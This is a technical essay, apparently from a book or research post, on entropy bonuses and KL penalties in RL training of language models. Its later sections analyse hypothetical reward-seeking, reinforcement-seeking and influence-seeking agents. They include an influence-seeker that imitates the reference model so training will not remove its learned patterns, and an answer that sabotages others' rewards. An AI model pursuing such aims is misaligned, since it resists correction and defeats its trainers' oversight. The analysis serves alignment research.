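Counting later entropy in the return can do harm when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) tests this on a chain of five positions, where the agent starts at the left end and finishes at the right. Each step before the end gives a reward of −0.05, so the agent should finish quickly. With α fixed at 0.2, an agent that acts at random has an entropy of about 0.7 nats, which adds about 0.14 to the reward at each step. Each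 step before the end then gives about +0.09 in total, and the agent stops receiving this reward when it finishes. Soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, made hardly any progress on this task. When Yu and colleagues removed entropy from the return but kept the one-step bonus, the agent learned to finish.

A similar failure occurred in a simulated two-legged robot trained to walk forward. Partway through training, it did the splits and stayed still, which kept the episode going until the time limit and earned entropy reward at each step. The robot took a long time to recover, even though the algorithm was lowering the entropy weight α during training. In a version of the chain task with no terminal state, all the variants reached the best possible result, which supports the explanation that the failure comes from how episodes end.

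An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference by a small constant, which the agent receives at every step. This constant encourages longer episodes. In another Atari experiment, Schulman and colleagues tried both terms in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. The entropy bonus did slightly better than the standard method, and the KL penalty did worse. They suggest that the benefit may have come from the constant rather than from the entropy.

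When answers vary in length and the return at each token includes the terms from later tokens, an entropy bonus can favour longer answers while a KL penalty with a uniform reference favours shorter ones, even though the two have the same gradient at any single token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a policy entropy of 1 nat per token, an entropy bonus of weight α adds 100α to the return for a hundred extra tokens. A KL penalty of the same weight subtracts about 980α, because the KL at each token is log 50,000, or 10.8 nats, minus the 1 nat of entropy.

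### Randomness as a hedge

When the rewards are known, a policy never needs to randomise to maximise them, because some single action is always at least as good as any mixture. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, showed that when an adversary may alter the rewards, a policy that keeps its choices spread out can be the best way to maximise ordinary reward, so randomness need not be a goal in itself.

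Eysenbach and Levine's example has two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. The adversary chooses any probability distribution q over the actions and adds −log q to the reward of each. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary gives that action probability 1, which adds nothing to its reward, and the agent gets 2. If the agent instead takes the first action 73% of the time, the maximum-entropy policy for α = 1, the adversary's best reply is to copy the agent's probabilities. This adds 0.31 to the first reward and 1.31 to the second, so both become 2.31, and no other q can bring the agent's average below that. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for any policy, the lowest average reward the adversary can force equals the average original reward plus the policy's entropy.

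This adversary can only add reward, so the agent's average under the original rewards, 1.73, is lower than its supposed worst case. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, accept that the method therefore isn't robust to the reward function it was trained on. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, reach the opposite conclusion by using a divergence from a reference policy instead of the entropy. With a uniform reference, this subtracts log 2 from both altered rewards, so each becomes 1.62 and the guarantee also covers the original rewards.

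Brekelmans and colleagues' analysis also covers KL penalties with other reference policies. The altered reward that is worst for a given policy is the adjusted reward. In the three-answer example, the adversary would cut C's reward from 2 to −0.64 and raise A's from 0 to 1.95. A KL penalty thus has the same effect as assuming that the score is most inflated for the answers the policy has come to favour most, relative to the reference model. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that, for a broad class of such penalties, the best penalised policy is also a best policy under a worst-case reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) states the general result as an equivalence between penalising a policy and being uncertain about its rewards.

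The experiments in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper mostly changed the environment rather than the reward. On a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, they searched for the shift of the hole that was worst for each policy. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both nearly always succeeded when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Beyond that, neither did. This robustness required a fairly large α, and their theorem for changed environments also requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that maximising entropy can make training fail altogether on control tasks that need precise actions.

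Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper has a second route to random behaviour that needs no adversary. Suppose that a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and that the agent looks in one jar at a time, with the same probabilities on each attempt, until it finds the cookie. Always looking left could take forever. The expected number of attempts is lowest when the agent chooses in proportion to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which means looking left two-thirds of the time:

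```
always left:       infinite
left 80%:          0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 2.0 attempts
left two-thirds:   0.8/0.667 + 0.2/0.333 = 1.8 attempts
```

Maximum-entropy training produces this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. The result holds only if the agent cannot remember its failures. An agent with a memory would look left and then right, with no randomness, and would need 1.2 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine also use the example of a physician who tries one treatment after another, but a physician who keeps notes is like the agent with a memory.

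An agent's varied choices are therefore weak evidence that its objective rewards variety. The same 73/27 split could come from an entropy term or from maximising reward in the worst case. Uncertainty about the rewards isn't enough to produce the split, because an agent that maximises its average reward across the possibilities still has a single best action. Eysenbach and Levine say that neither of their two problems is one of maximising expected utility. The two explanations could be separated by testing an agent that knows the rewards are 2 and 1. It would have no reason to hedge by taking the second action, but an entropy term would still favour taking it 27% of the time.

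## Where training settles when score and penalty both count

In the three-answer example, the first update made C, the highest-scoring answer, more likely, but an update to a policy that already wrote C 70% of the time made C less likely. Somewhere between these two policies, the score and the KL penalty balance, and training stops changing the policy. As long as β is above zero, a short formula gives that balance point for any scores and any reference model.

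### Deriving the optimal policy

Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. This defines a new distribution, π*:

```
π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z
Z     = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)
```

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives each answer's score in terms of π*:

```
r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z
```

Substituting this for r in the adjusted reward makes π_ref cancel:

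```
r − β log(π/π_ref) = β log Z − β log(π/π*)
```

The objective J is the average of the left-hand side over the policy's answers. On the right, the average of log(π/π*) is a KL divergence, so

```
J = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)
```

Z depends on the scores and the reference model but not on the policy, so training can raise J only by reducing the divergence from π*. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the policy is π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes J. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model, gives the same derivation. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

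Here is the calculation for the three answers with β = 1, where Z is 1.749:

| Answer | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Product | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.680 | 0.389 |
| C | 0.05 | 7.39 | 0.369 | 0.211 |

The best policy writes C four times as often as the reference model does, but it still writes A, the lowest-scoring answer, most often.

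### Equal adjusted rewards

When π equals π*, the term log(π/π*) is zero for every answer, so every answer has the same adjusted reward, β log Z:

| Answer | Score | Log-ratio | Adjusted reward | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.559 | 0.559 | 0 |
| B | 1 | +0.441 | 0.559 | 0 |
| C | 2 | +1.441 | 0.559 | 0 |

The baseline is the average adjusted reward, which is also 0.559, so the advantage that multiplies the gradient is zero for every sampled answer, not only on average. If a trainer samples four answers from π* and compares their adjusted rewards, all four advantages are zero.

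The reward model still scores C two points higher than A, and without the penalty the reinforcements at this policy would be −0.81 for A and +1.19 for C. A score-seeker would still choose C, while a reinforcement-seeker would have no preference among the answers.

The derivation also gives the reinforcement at any other policy:

```
reinforcement = β × [ KL(π‖π*) − log(π/π*) ]
```

The score enters this expression only through π*. An answer gains when the policy writes it less often than π* would, and loses when the policy writes it more often. At the drifted policy, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, A's reinforcement was +1.95 because the policy wrote it a quarter as often as π* would.

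### How β moves the balance point

| β | A | B | C | Average score | KL from the reference | Shared adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.675 | 0.266 | 0.059 | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 1.70 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a β near zero lets it collapse onto C. In every row, the three adjusted rewards are equal. Even at β = 0.1, where the policy almost always produces C, a rare A in a batch would have the same adjusted reward as C.

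The same β can have very different effects on different prompts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for checkers that score correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. For the optimal policy to be correct 90% of the time, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests that trainers choose a target success rate and calculate β from it, which requires an estimate of the reference model's success rate.

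### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the weight of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1, giving a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and training as a way to approximate the posterior. On this reading, the KL penalty turns score maximisation into a Bayesian update of the reference model, so it needs no separate justification as a safeguard.

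Korbak and colleagues first consider training without a KL penalty. If one answer has the highest score, the policy that maximises the average score writes only that answer. They stress that better exploration or a better reward model wouldn't change this. They regard the result as a defect even when the answer is the best one, because a language model's probability distribution contains information. For larger models, it often gives a well-calibrated measure of uncertainty.

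They also distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The trainer may define the wrong target distribution, or training may fail to reach the right one. A target can also be reached without training. If answers must contain no swear words, a program can sample from the reference model and discard any answer that has one, and the remaining answers will follow the posterior exactly.

The Bayesian reading fits less well at the values of β that trainers use. In a reward model like InstructGPT's, a one-point lead means the labeller favours that answer by odds of about 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, the lead multiplies the answer's relative probability by the same factor. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is like counting one labeller's mild preference as fifty independent pieces of evidence.

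A more basic objection is that keeping the policy close to the original distribution is a stopgap for a badly specified reward. Someone who wants one answer to a question has no reason to sample at random from answers that look worse than the best one. Someone who wants ten different answers can reward variety. Neither person wants resemblance to web text, and a reward that captured what they did want would make the penalty unnecessary. On this view the penalty is still useful in practice, because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than people can correct the reward model.

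Defenders of the KL penalty argue that nobody has a reward model that is right about every text. If that remains true, the prior can help specify the task, and the reward model only needs to be reliable on text that people might plausibly write. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this for coherence in their style tasks. The case for the prior is also stronger for a system meant to predict the world than for one meant to act in it, since a predictor's job is to match a distribution. Both sides can accept the formula, and they disagree mostly about how good rewards can become and what the model is for.

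### Why the optimum is often concentrated

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the reference model's diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and conclude that at common settings it is concentrated on very few answers, so that a loss of diversity is what correct training should produce. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

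```
log(π*(y1)/π*(y2)) = log(π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)) + (r(y1) − r(y2))/β
```

Suppose the reference model assigns two answers equal probability and their scores differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the last term is 100, and the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as often.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that π* gives some probability to every answer the reference model can write. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because sampling will almost never produce an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

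The ratio also shows how β balances score against reference probability. In the three-answer example, C becomes more likely than B once β falls below 0.62, which is their score difference of 1 divided by the difference of 1.61 in their reference log-probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a similar prediction on a simulated policy with a hundred possible outputs and two high-scoring regions. They calculated that the policy's preference would switch at a β of about 0.132, and in training it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

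When two answers have the same score, the last term is zero and the ratio is simply the reference model's. Automatic checkers produce this situation all the time, because they usually give every correct answer a 1. Suppose that a model can solve a problem by its usual method or by a rare one:

| Answer | Score | Reference model | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 1 | 0.30 | 0.526 | 0.937 |
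| Correct, rare method | 1 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.062 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.68 | 0.439 | under 0.001 |

The usual method is 15 times as likely as the rare one in every column. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the correct ones, so the optimum keeps an imbalance that the reference model already had. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. "Collapse" is a strong word for this case, since the rare method's probability has tripled.

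The rare method would need to score β × log 15 higher than the common one to become equally likely, or 0.27 points at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding this amount to the reward. Their method picks the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model, then raises the reward of every other good answer by β times the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under that model. All the good answers then have equal probability at the optimum.

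The modified reward was tested on a language model with three billion parameters, in a task where the ordinary reward was 1 point for producing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually "1", which the model had favoured before training. With the modified reward, many runs produced the two about equally often.

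The optimum explains only part of this result. It preserves the reference model's ratio, so unless that ratio was already extreme, a run that drops one number altogether has gone past the optimum. This is probably because the objective is almost flat there. In the table above, dropping the rare method would add only 0.065 nats of KL divergence, which at β = 0.001 lowers the objective by 0.000065 points. Random variation in which answers the trainer samples could easily outweigh so small a difference. Dymetman points out that without a penalty all mixtures of correct answers are equally good, and that the objective's preference for the filtered model among them fades as β shrinks.

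Other papers explain mode collapse differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising the average score, and holds that the KL term only opposes that pressure. This fits the case of unequal scores, where the score alone favours a single answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the direction of the divergence. Minimising KL(π‖π*) is "mode-seeking", meaning that a policy that can't match a target with several peaks tends to settle on one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that a sufficiently flexible policy can match the whole target, so the direction doesn't affect where it ends up.

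In a toy model by Dymetman, the result of training depends heavily on how flexible the policy is. The possible answers are the 27 sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no direct access to the first token when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one. Fitting the same kind of policy to minimise the divergence in the other direction, of the filtered model from the policy, kept more variety but gave correct sequences only 39% of the time, against about 35% for the reference model. Large language models are far more flexible than this policy, although Dymetman cites proofs that even simple checkers can define filtered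 models that no model writing token by token can match.

### With an entropy bonus

GX-Chen and colleagues also solve the case where the trainer adds an entropy bonus of weight α to the KL penalty:

```
π* ∝ π_ref^(β/(α+β)) × exp( r/(α+β) )
```

The bonus flattens the reference model's preferences and also weakens the effect of the scores. For the three answers:

| Terms in the objective | A | B | C |
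|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| Both, α = β = 1 | 0.369 | 0.363 | 0.268 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

With only an entropy bonus, the optimal policy always gives a better-scored answer a higher probability than a worse-scored one. A KL penalty can reverse that order because it also depends on the probability the reference model assigns to each answer. When either the entropy coefficient α or the KL coefficient β is small, the policy still concentrates on the best-scored answers.

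### When training ends somewhere else

The formula assumes that training follows the exact gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). GRPO usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss, which has the gradient of the opposite divergence on average, and the policy then settles at a different point. GX-Chen and colleagues derive it:

```
π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))
```

Λ is a constant, larger than the highest score, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three answers at β = 1 it is about 2.11:

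| Answer | Reference probability | Optimum with the exact gradient | Optimum with k3 in the loss | Adjusted reward at the k3 optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.331 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.389 | 0.225 | 1.11 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.211 | 0.444 | −0.18 |

B ends up less likely than under the reference model, even though it scores well above that model's average of 0.35. Reinforcement is again zero for every answer because each answer's advantage cancels its k3 term, but the adjusted rewards are no longer equal.

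GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores moves the policy further still. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that, with this division, the policy no longer settles at an exponential tilt of the reference model. With large groups, C's probability in the example would rise to about 0.51. Vojnovic and Yun expect the result to reflect mainly the scores when β is 0.04, the TRL library's default at the time.

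Training also has to last long enough to reach the optimum. If β is tiny and one answer scores best, π* produces almost nothing else, and its KL divergence from the reference model is close to minus the log-probability of that answer. For a 200-token answer with an average probability of 0.6 per token under the reference model, that is about 100 nats. A run that stops at 10 nats is far from the optimum, and differences in score still largely determine what its updates reinforce. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account explains little about how training approaches the optimum. Earlier work had found that the average score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, and the Bayesian reading doesn't explain why.

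The reference model also has to stay fixed. If a trainer reaches π* and then makes that policy the new reference model, the next optimum includes the factor exp(r/β) twice, which has the same effect as halving β. In the example, one such reset raises C's final probability from 0.211 to 0.517. If the trainer drops the penalty, as many recipes for reasoning models do, no π* exists, and training keeps reinforcing higher-scoring answers for as long as the policy writes answers with different scores.

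## What agents with different aims would do about the penalty

Score-seekers and reinforcement-seekers belong to a larger family of possible agents. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen describes the family using a causal chain, where an agent could care about any link. An action leads to reward, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the action, and reinforcement determines which patterns of thought still influence the model once people are using it.

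The classic reward-seeker wants reward on the episode, where an episode is a set of actions that share a reward. Another agent might want return on the action, which is the total reward from that action onwards, with a factor γ that discounts later rewards:

```
return at step t = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + ...
```

An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping the model's behaviour and would give up reward to do so. Mallen calls all of these agents fitness-seekers because each aims at selection by training or at a close cause of it. Schemers, by contrast, want selection only as a means to some further goal.

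Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an answer. Without discounting, every action's return then equals the episode's reward, so an agent that seeks return behaves the same as one that seeks episode reward. Where the two differ, Mallen expects training to favour the agent that seeks return, because once you know an action's return, also knowing the episode's reward doesn't help you predict how strongly the update will reinforce that action.

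Mallen doesn't discuss KL penalties. The predictions about them below extend his taxonomy and are not his own claims.

### Each aim under each placement

When the KL penalty is in the reward, the episode has more than one reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the reward-model score usually arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread across the tokens. The return for the third token therefore leaves out the penalties on the first two. Without discounting, this doesn't change an agent's choices, because the earlier penalties are already fixed by the third token, so whatever maximises the return from that point also maximises the total. Mallen's claim holds here because everything that affects reinforcement does so through the return.

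The claim fails when the penalty is in the loss. The trainer computes the return from the score alone and adds the penalty's gradient afterwards, so two answers with the same return can get different reinforcement. A reinforcement-seeker, which cares about the final multiplier regardless of which terms go into it, is then a different agent from Mallen's return-seeker. Mallen allows for this, noting that quirks of the training algorithm can mean that getting the highest return isn't the best way to be selected.

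Here is what each agent would choose in the three-answer example with β = 1, if it picked one answer and took the policy's current probabilities as given:

| What the agent seeks | First step | After drift, penalty in the reward | After drift, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | C | C | C |
| Reward on the episode | C | A | C |
| Return on the action | C | A | C |
| Reinforcement | C | A | A |

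The score-seeker ignores the reference model throughout. Mallen's definition of a reward-seeker covers both this agent and one that wants a high value of the reward variable in the training code, but the two behave differently when the reward includes the KL penalty. The agent that wants a high value of the reward variable will give up β points of score for each nat of log-ratio it avoids, while the score-seeker will give up none.

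If the trainer moves the penalty into the loss, the reward variable contains only the score, and the two agents agree again. So an agent that sought reward in this sense would care about its reference model in one training run and not in another, depending on whether an engineer had put the penalty in the reward or in the loss.

A reinforcement-seeker counts the KL penalty whether it is in the reward or in the loss, except when the loss uses the k1 estimator. That estimator adds the same number to every answer's multiplier, so it gives a reinforcement-seeker no reason to prefer one answer to another. An engineer might believe that such a run has a KL penalty, but an agent that understood the code would know it could ignore the penalty.

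The differences in the table depend on a large β. With InstructGPT's value of 0.02, all four agents would still choose C after the drift. When the penalty is part of the reward, a reinforcement-seeker and a score-seeker disagree only if the difference between two answers' scores is smaller than β times the difference between their log-ratios. With β at 0.02, the reinforcement-seeker would therefore make nearly the same choices as the score-seeker when one answer scores clearly higher, and the penalty would change its choices mainly when the scores are close.

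A penalty applied token by token in the loss can also create conflicts between parts of one answer. In the earlier example of two opening sentences, X and Y, the policy drifts 5 nats from the reference model after X and not at all after Y. Suppose X leads to a score of 1.2, Y leads to a score of 1.0, and β is 0.1.

| Opening | Score | Reinforcement of the opening, penalty in the reward | Reinforcement of the opening, per-token loss |
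|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Y | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The figures are before the baseline is subtracted. An agent that cares only about the reinforcement of its current choice chooses Y if the penalty is in the reward. If the penalty is a per-token loss, the agent opens with X, and the penalty falls on the later tokens. Mallen calls this kind of agent perfectly selfish, because each action is chosen only for its own reinforcement. He thinks such an aim is somewhat less plausible when an action is a single token, since the agent would have little room to reason about it. The aim is easier to imagine in an agent whose actions are whole messages or commands.

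An influence-seeker is harder to predict. Suppose that reinforcement learning has produced a pattern of thought that the reference model lacks, and that this pattern favours whatever will preserve it. The KL penalty acts against every difference between the policy and the reference model. At β = 0.02, a habit that makes certain answers 3 nats more likely has to raise the score by about 0.06 points, or the updates will gradually remove it. The influence-seeker would therefore treat the penalty as a threat to manage, and would do best to behave like the reference model wherever being different doesn't raise the score. If a pattern was already in the reference model, the penalty tends to restore it whenever other updates weaken it.

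Positive reinforcement might not strengthen the new pattern. In the three-answer example, A has a reinforcement of +1.95 after the drift when the penalty is in the reward. But the reference model wrote A 70% of the time without the new pattern, so the update could make A more likely by strengthening the old habits and weakening the new pattern. The reinforcement is one number for the whole answer, and it doesn't determine which of the model's computations the update strengthens.

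Clipping is another reason to distinguish influence from return. Mallen notes that once clipping takes effect, usually after an action's probability has changed by about 20%, a higher return brings no further selection. He suggests that this may favour influence-seekers over return-seekers. In GRPO, the KL loss is outside the clip, so it would then be the only part of the loss still acting on the agent, and an agent that followed only its return would ignore it.

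### Two preferences inside closeness

So far, the reinforcement-seeker looks like an agent that wants to stay close to its reference model whenever the penalty has any effect. That description is misleading, because a KL penalty contains an entropy bonus as well as a pull towards the reference model. An agent that counts the penalty therefore has two separate preferences, one for answers that the reference model finds likely (the β × log π_ref part) and one for answers that the agent itself rarely gives (the −β × log π part). Suppose that X and Y are now two complete answers with the same score. The reference model writes X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, and training has pushed the policy to 99% and 1%. The contributions below are in units of β:

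| Answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | From being likely under the reference model | From being rare under the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.3 | +4.6 | +2.3 |

With the penalty in the reward, a reinforcement-seeker would choose Y, the answer the reference model usually avoids. An update that makes Y more likely brings the policy closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, because it moves the policy's probability of Y from 1% back towards the reference model's 10%. Someone who saw only this one choice would think the agent was departing from the reference model.

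If the agent then wrote Y every time, Y's log-ratio would rise to 2.3 nats and X would become the better choice. An agent that simply liked to write what the reference model would write would always choose X, which is the deterministic behaviour that Jaques and colleagues predicted for a reward that includes log π_ref alone. Because it would never write Y, its policy would still differ from the reference model's by 0.1 nats. This agent fits the everyday meaning of "wanting to stay close", but it isn't the one that the KL penalty reinforces.

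An entropy bonus only favors rare answers, so a reinforcement-seeker trained with this bonus and no KL penalty would have a reason to be unpredictable but no reason to care about a reference model.

### Choosing an answer or choosing a policy

In the example with X and Y, the value of an act depends on how likely the agent was to choose it, a structure decision theorists know well. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study reinforcement learning when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They treat the policy as the agent's "decision" and the action sampled from it as the "act".

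One of their cases is Death in Damascus. Death will come tomorrow to either Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent must be in the other city to survive. Death has predicted the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. An agent that always chooses the same city meets Death there and would have done better to choose the other. The best the agent can do is choose each city half the time, which makes both cities equally good.

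A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Death in Damascus, the even split is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that an agent that learns the value of each action, and comes to choose the highest-valued one, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. It may also never settle.

With the KL penalty in the reward, π*, the policy at which training settles, is the only ratifiable one. Under any other policy, some answers have a higher adjusted reward than others. If the policy never wrote an answer that the reference model could write, that answer's log-ratio would be minus infinity and its adjusted reward would be infinite. The conclusion about π* follows from the formula for the adjusted reward. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly, because it assumes bounded rewards and agents that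 learn action values, whereas trainers of language models mostly use policy gradients.

At π*, the policy that the penalty favours, every answer has the same adjusted reward, so an agent choosing one answer at a time is indifferent and has no reason to write the three answers in the proportions 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. If it broke every tie in favour of A, it would soon be writing only A, and C would become much more attractive. Caring about the reinforcement of single answers therefore can't keep an agent at π*, but training can, because it corrects the probabilities after each batch.

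Bell and colleagues also define a weaker kind of ratifiability, which requires only that the actions a policy takes are equally good. Always writing C meets this requirement because there is no second answer to compare it with. Similarly, if every answer sampled in a training run is C, the baseline equals C's adjusted reward, so the reinforcement is zero and nothing moves the policy away from C. With β = 1, the objective is −1.0 for always writing C, compared with 0.56 for π*.

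An agent could also choose its whole policy at once. In its discussion of Newcomb-like environments, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason for decision procedures that evaluate policies directly. Such an agent, if it wanted a high average adjusted reward, would aim for π* and have a reason to randomise in the right proportions. This average falls in proportion to the policy's divergence from π*, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses that relationship to compare training methods. An agent could use this average to compare its own possible policies.

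An agent whose objective falls as the KL divergence grows is the best candidate for one that values closeness to the reference model. But it aims at a compromise between closeness and a high score, and when the penalty coefficient β is small, that compromise can be to write the best-scored answer almost every time.

An agent can't use average reinforcement to choose between policies when the penalty is in the reward, because the trainer subtracts the average reward as a baseline and so makes average reinforcement zero under every policy. An agent could still gain reinforcement for one sample at the expense of others. Mallen mentions that GRPO might select for an answer that sabotaged the rewards of the others in its group, because their lower scores would reduce its baseline.

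Without the baseline, an agent that chooses a whole policy has something to maximise, but its choice then depends on where the penalty is placed. With k3 in the loss, the reinforcement from the penalty averages zero for any policy that gives every answer some probability. This agent would therefore ignore the penalty and almost always write C. An agent that chooses one answer at a time would, after the drift, strongly favour A.

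Newcomb's problem has the same conflict. In Bell and colleagues' version, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one, whatever the agent's policy. But a predictor fills the opaque box according to that policy, so always taking one box yields 10 and always taking both yields 5. With k3 in the loss, a reinforcement-seeker that chooses answers would stay close to its reference model, but one that chooses policies would not.

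### How strongly training selects for caring

Something has to produce a concern for the reference model, even a well-defined one. Suppose two patterns of thought compete inside a model, one favouring the answer with the highest score and the other the answer with the highest adjusted reward. They favour different answers only when the scores are close, and the second pattern can gain at most β times the difference in log-ratios on a single answer.

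| Stage of training | Difference in log-ratios | Largest gain at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 nats | 0 points |
| Early | 0.5 nats | 0.01 points |
| After long drift | 10 nats | 0.2 points |

On the first step, a pattern that tracks only the score and one that also tracks the penalty do equally well on every prompt. Early on, tracking the score can gain a whole point by finding a better answer, while also tracking the penalty adds a hundredth of a point. The pressure to track the penalty grows as the policy drifts, but it disappears again if the policy reaches π*, where no answer is reinforced. A concern for the reference model would have to develop mainly between these two stages, after the model has had a long time to form other habits.

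The second pattern also requires the agent to estimate its log-ratio, and whether a language model can perceive this is a separate empirical question. But the gradient pulls the policy towards the reference model whether or not the policy represents that model, so an explicit concern would have to contribute something useful that this pull doesn't already provide.

### Habits instead of aims

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a general reason to doubt that agents would come to want any of these things. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning won't usually produce one, because reward "chisels" computations into a network without necessarily making the network want reward.

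His example is an agent that picks up trash while a person presses a button to reward it. When the reward arrives, the network has been processing the position of the trash and the movement of the agent's arm, so the update strengthens those computations. If the agent wasn't thinking about reward, the update doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward. Suppose the agent later works out what the button does. Pressing it would train the agent to press it more and put away less trash, so an agent whose existing motives concern trash has a reason not to press it.

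Training selects for agents that get high reward, but it also selects for whatever reliably comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner says that selection for high reward doesn't imply that agents will mainly pursue reward, because evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness and didn't produce animals that mainly pursue fitness.

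The KL penalty fits Turner's account particularly well, although he doesn't discuss it. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, with all of its habits. An update that reduces the KL divergence can revive a fading habit, such as finishing sentences or using the normal format, without creating any thought about reference models. In an accident Ziegler and colleagues reported, the KL term kept the text fluent after a programming error had reversed the score. We can explain that fluency without supposing that the model wanted to stay close to the reference model.

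Turner's argument has limits that matter for language models. It concerns policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment, and critics reply that such a method can still train a network that does its own planning towards reward. He also said he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining data includes text about reward and reinforcement learning, so the model may already have thoughts about them that an update could strengthen. Turner has since withdrawn his argument that such thoughts would arrive too late to become central.

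The 2022 essay also concedes that if the tasks are varied enough, each task-specific habit is useful only in its own setting, while a habit of thinking about reward is useful in all of them. Mallen makes a similar case for fitness-seeking. A single goal that applies everywhere is simple, and training may reinforce it in more circumstances than any narrow habit. It could also help on an unfamiliar task, where no existing habit fits but the agent can guess what training will reinforce. He doesn't claim that this will happen, and he allows that training could instead produce a "kludge" of many narrower motives that gets equally high reward.

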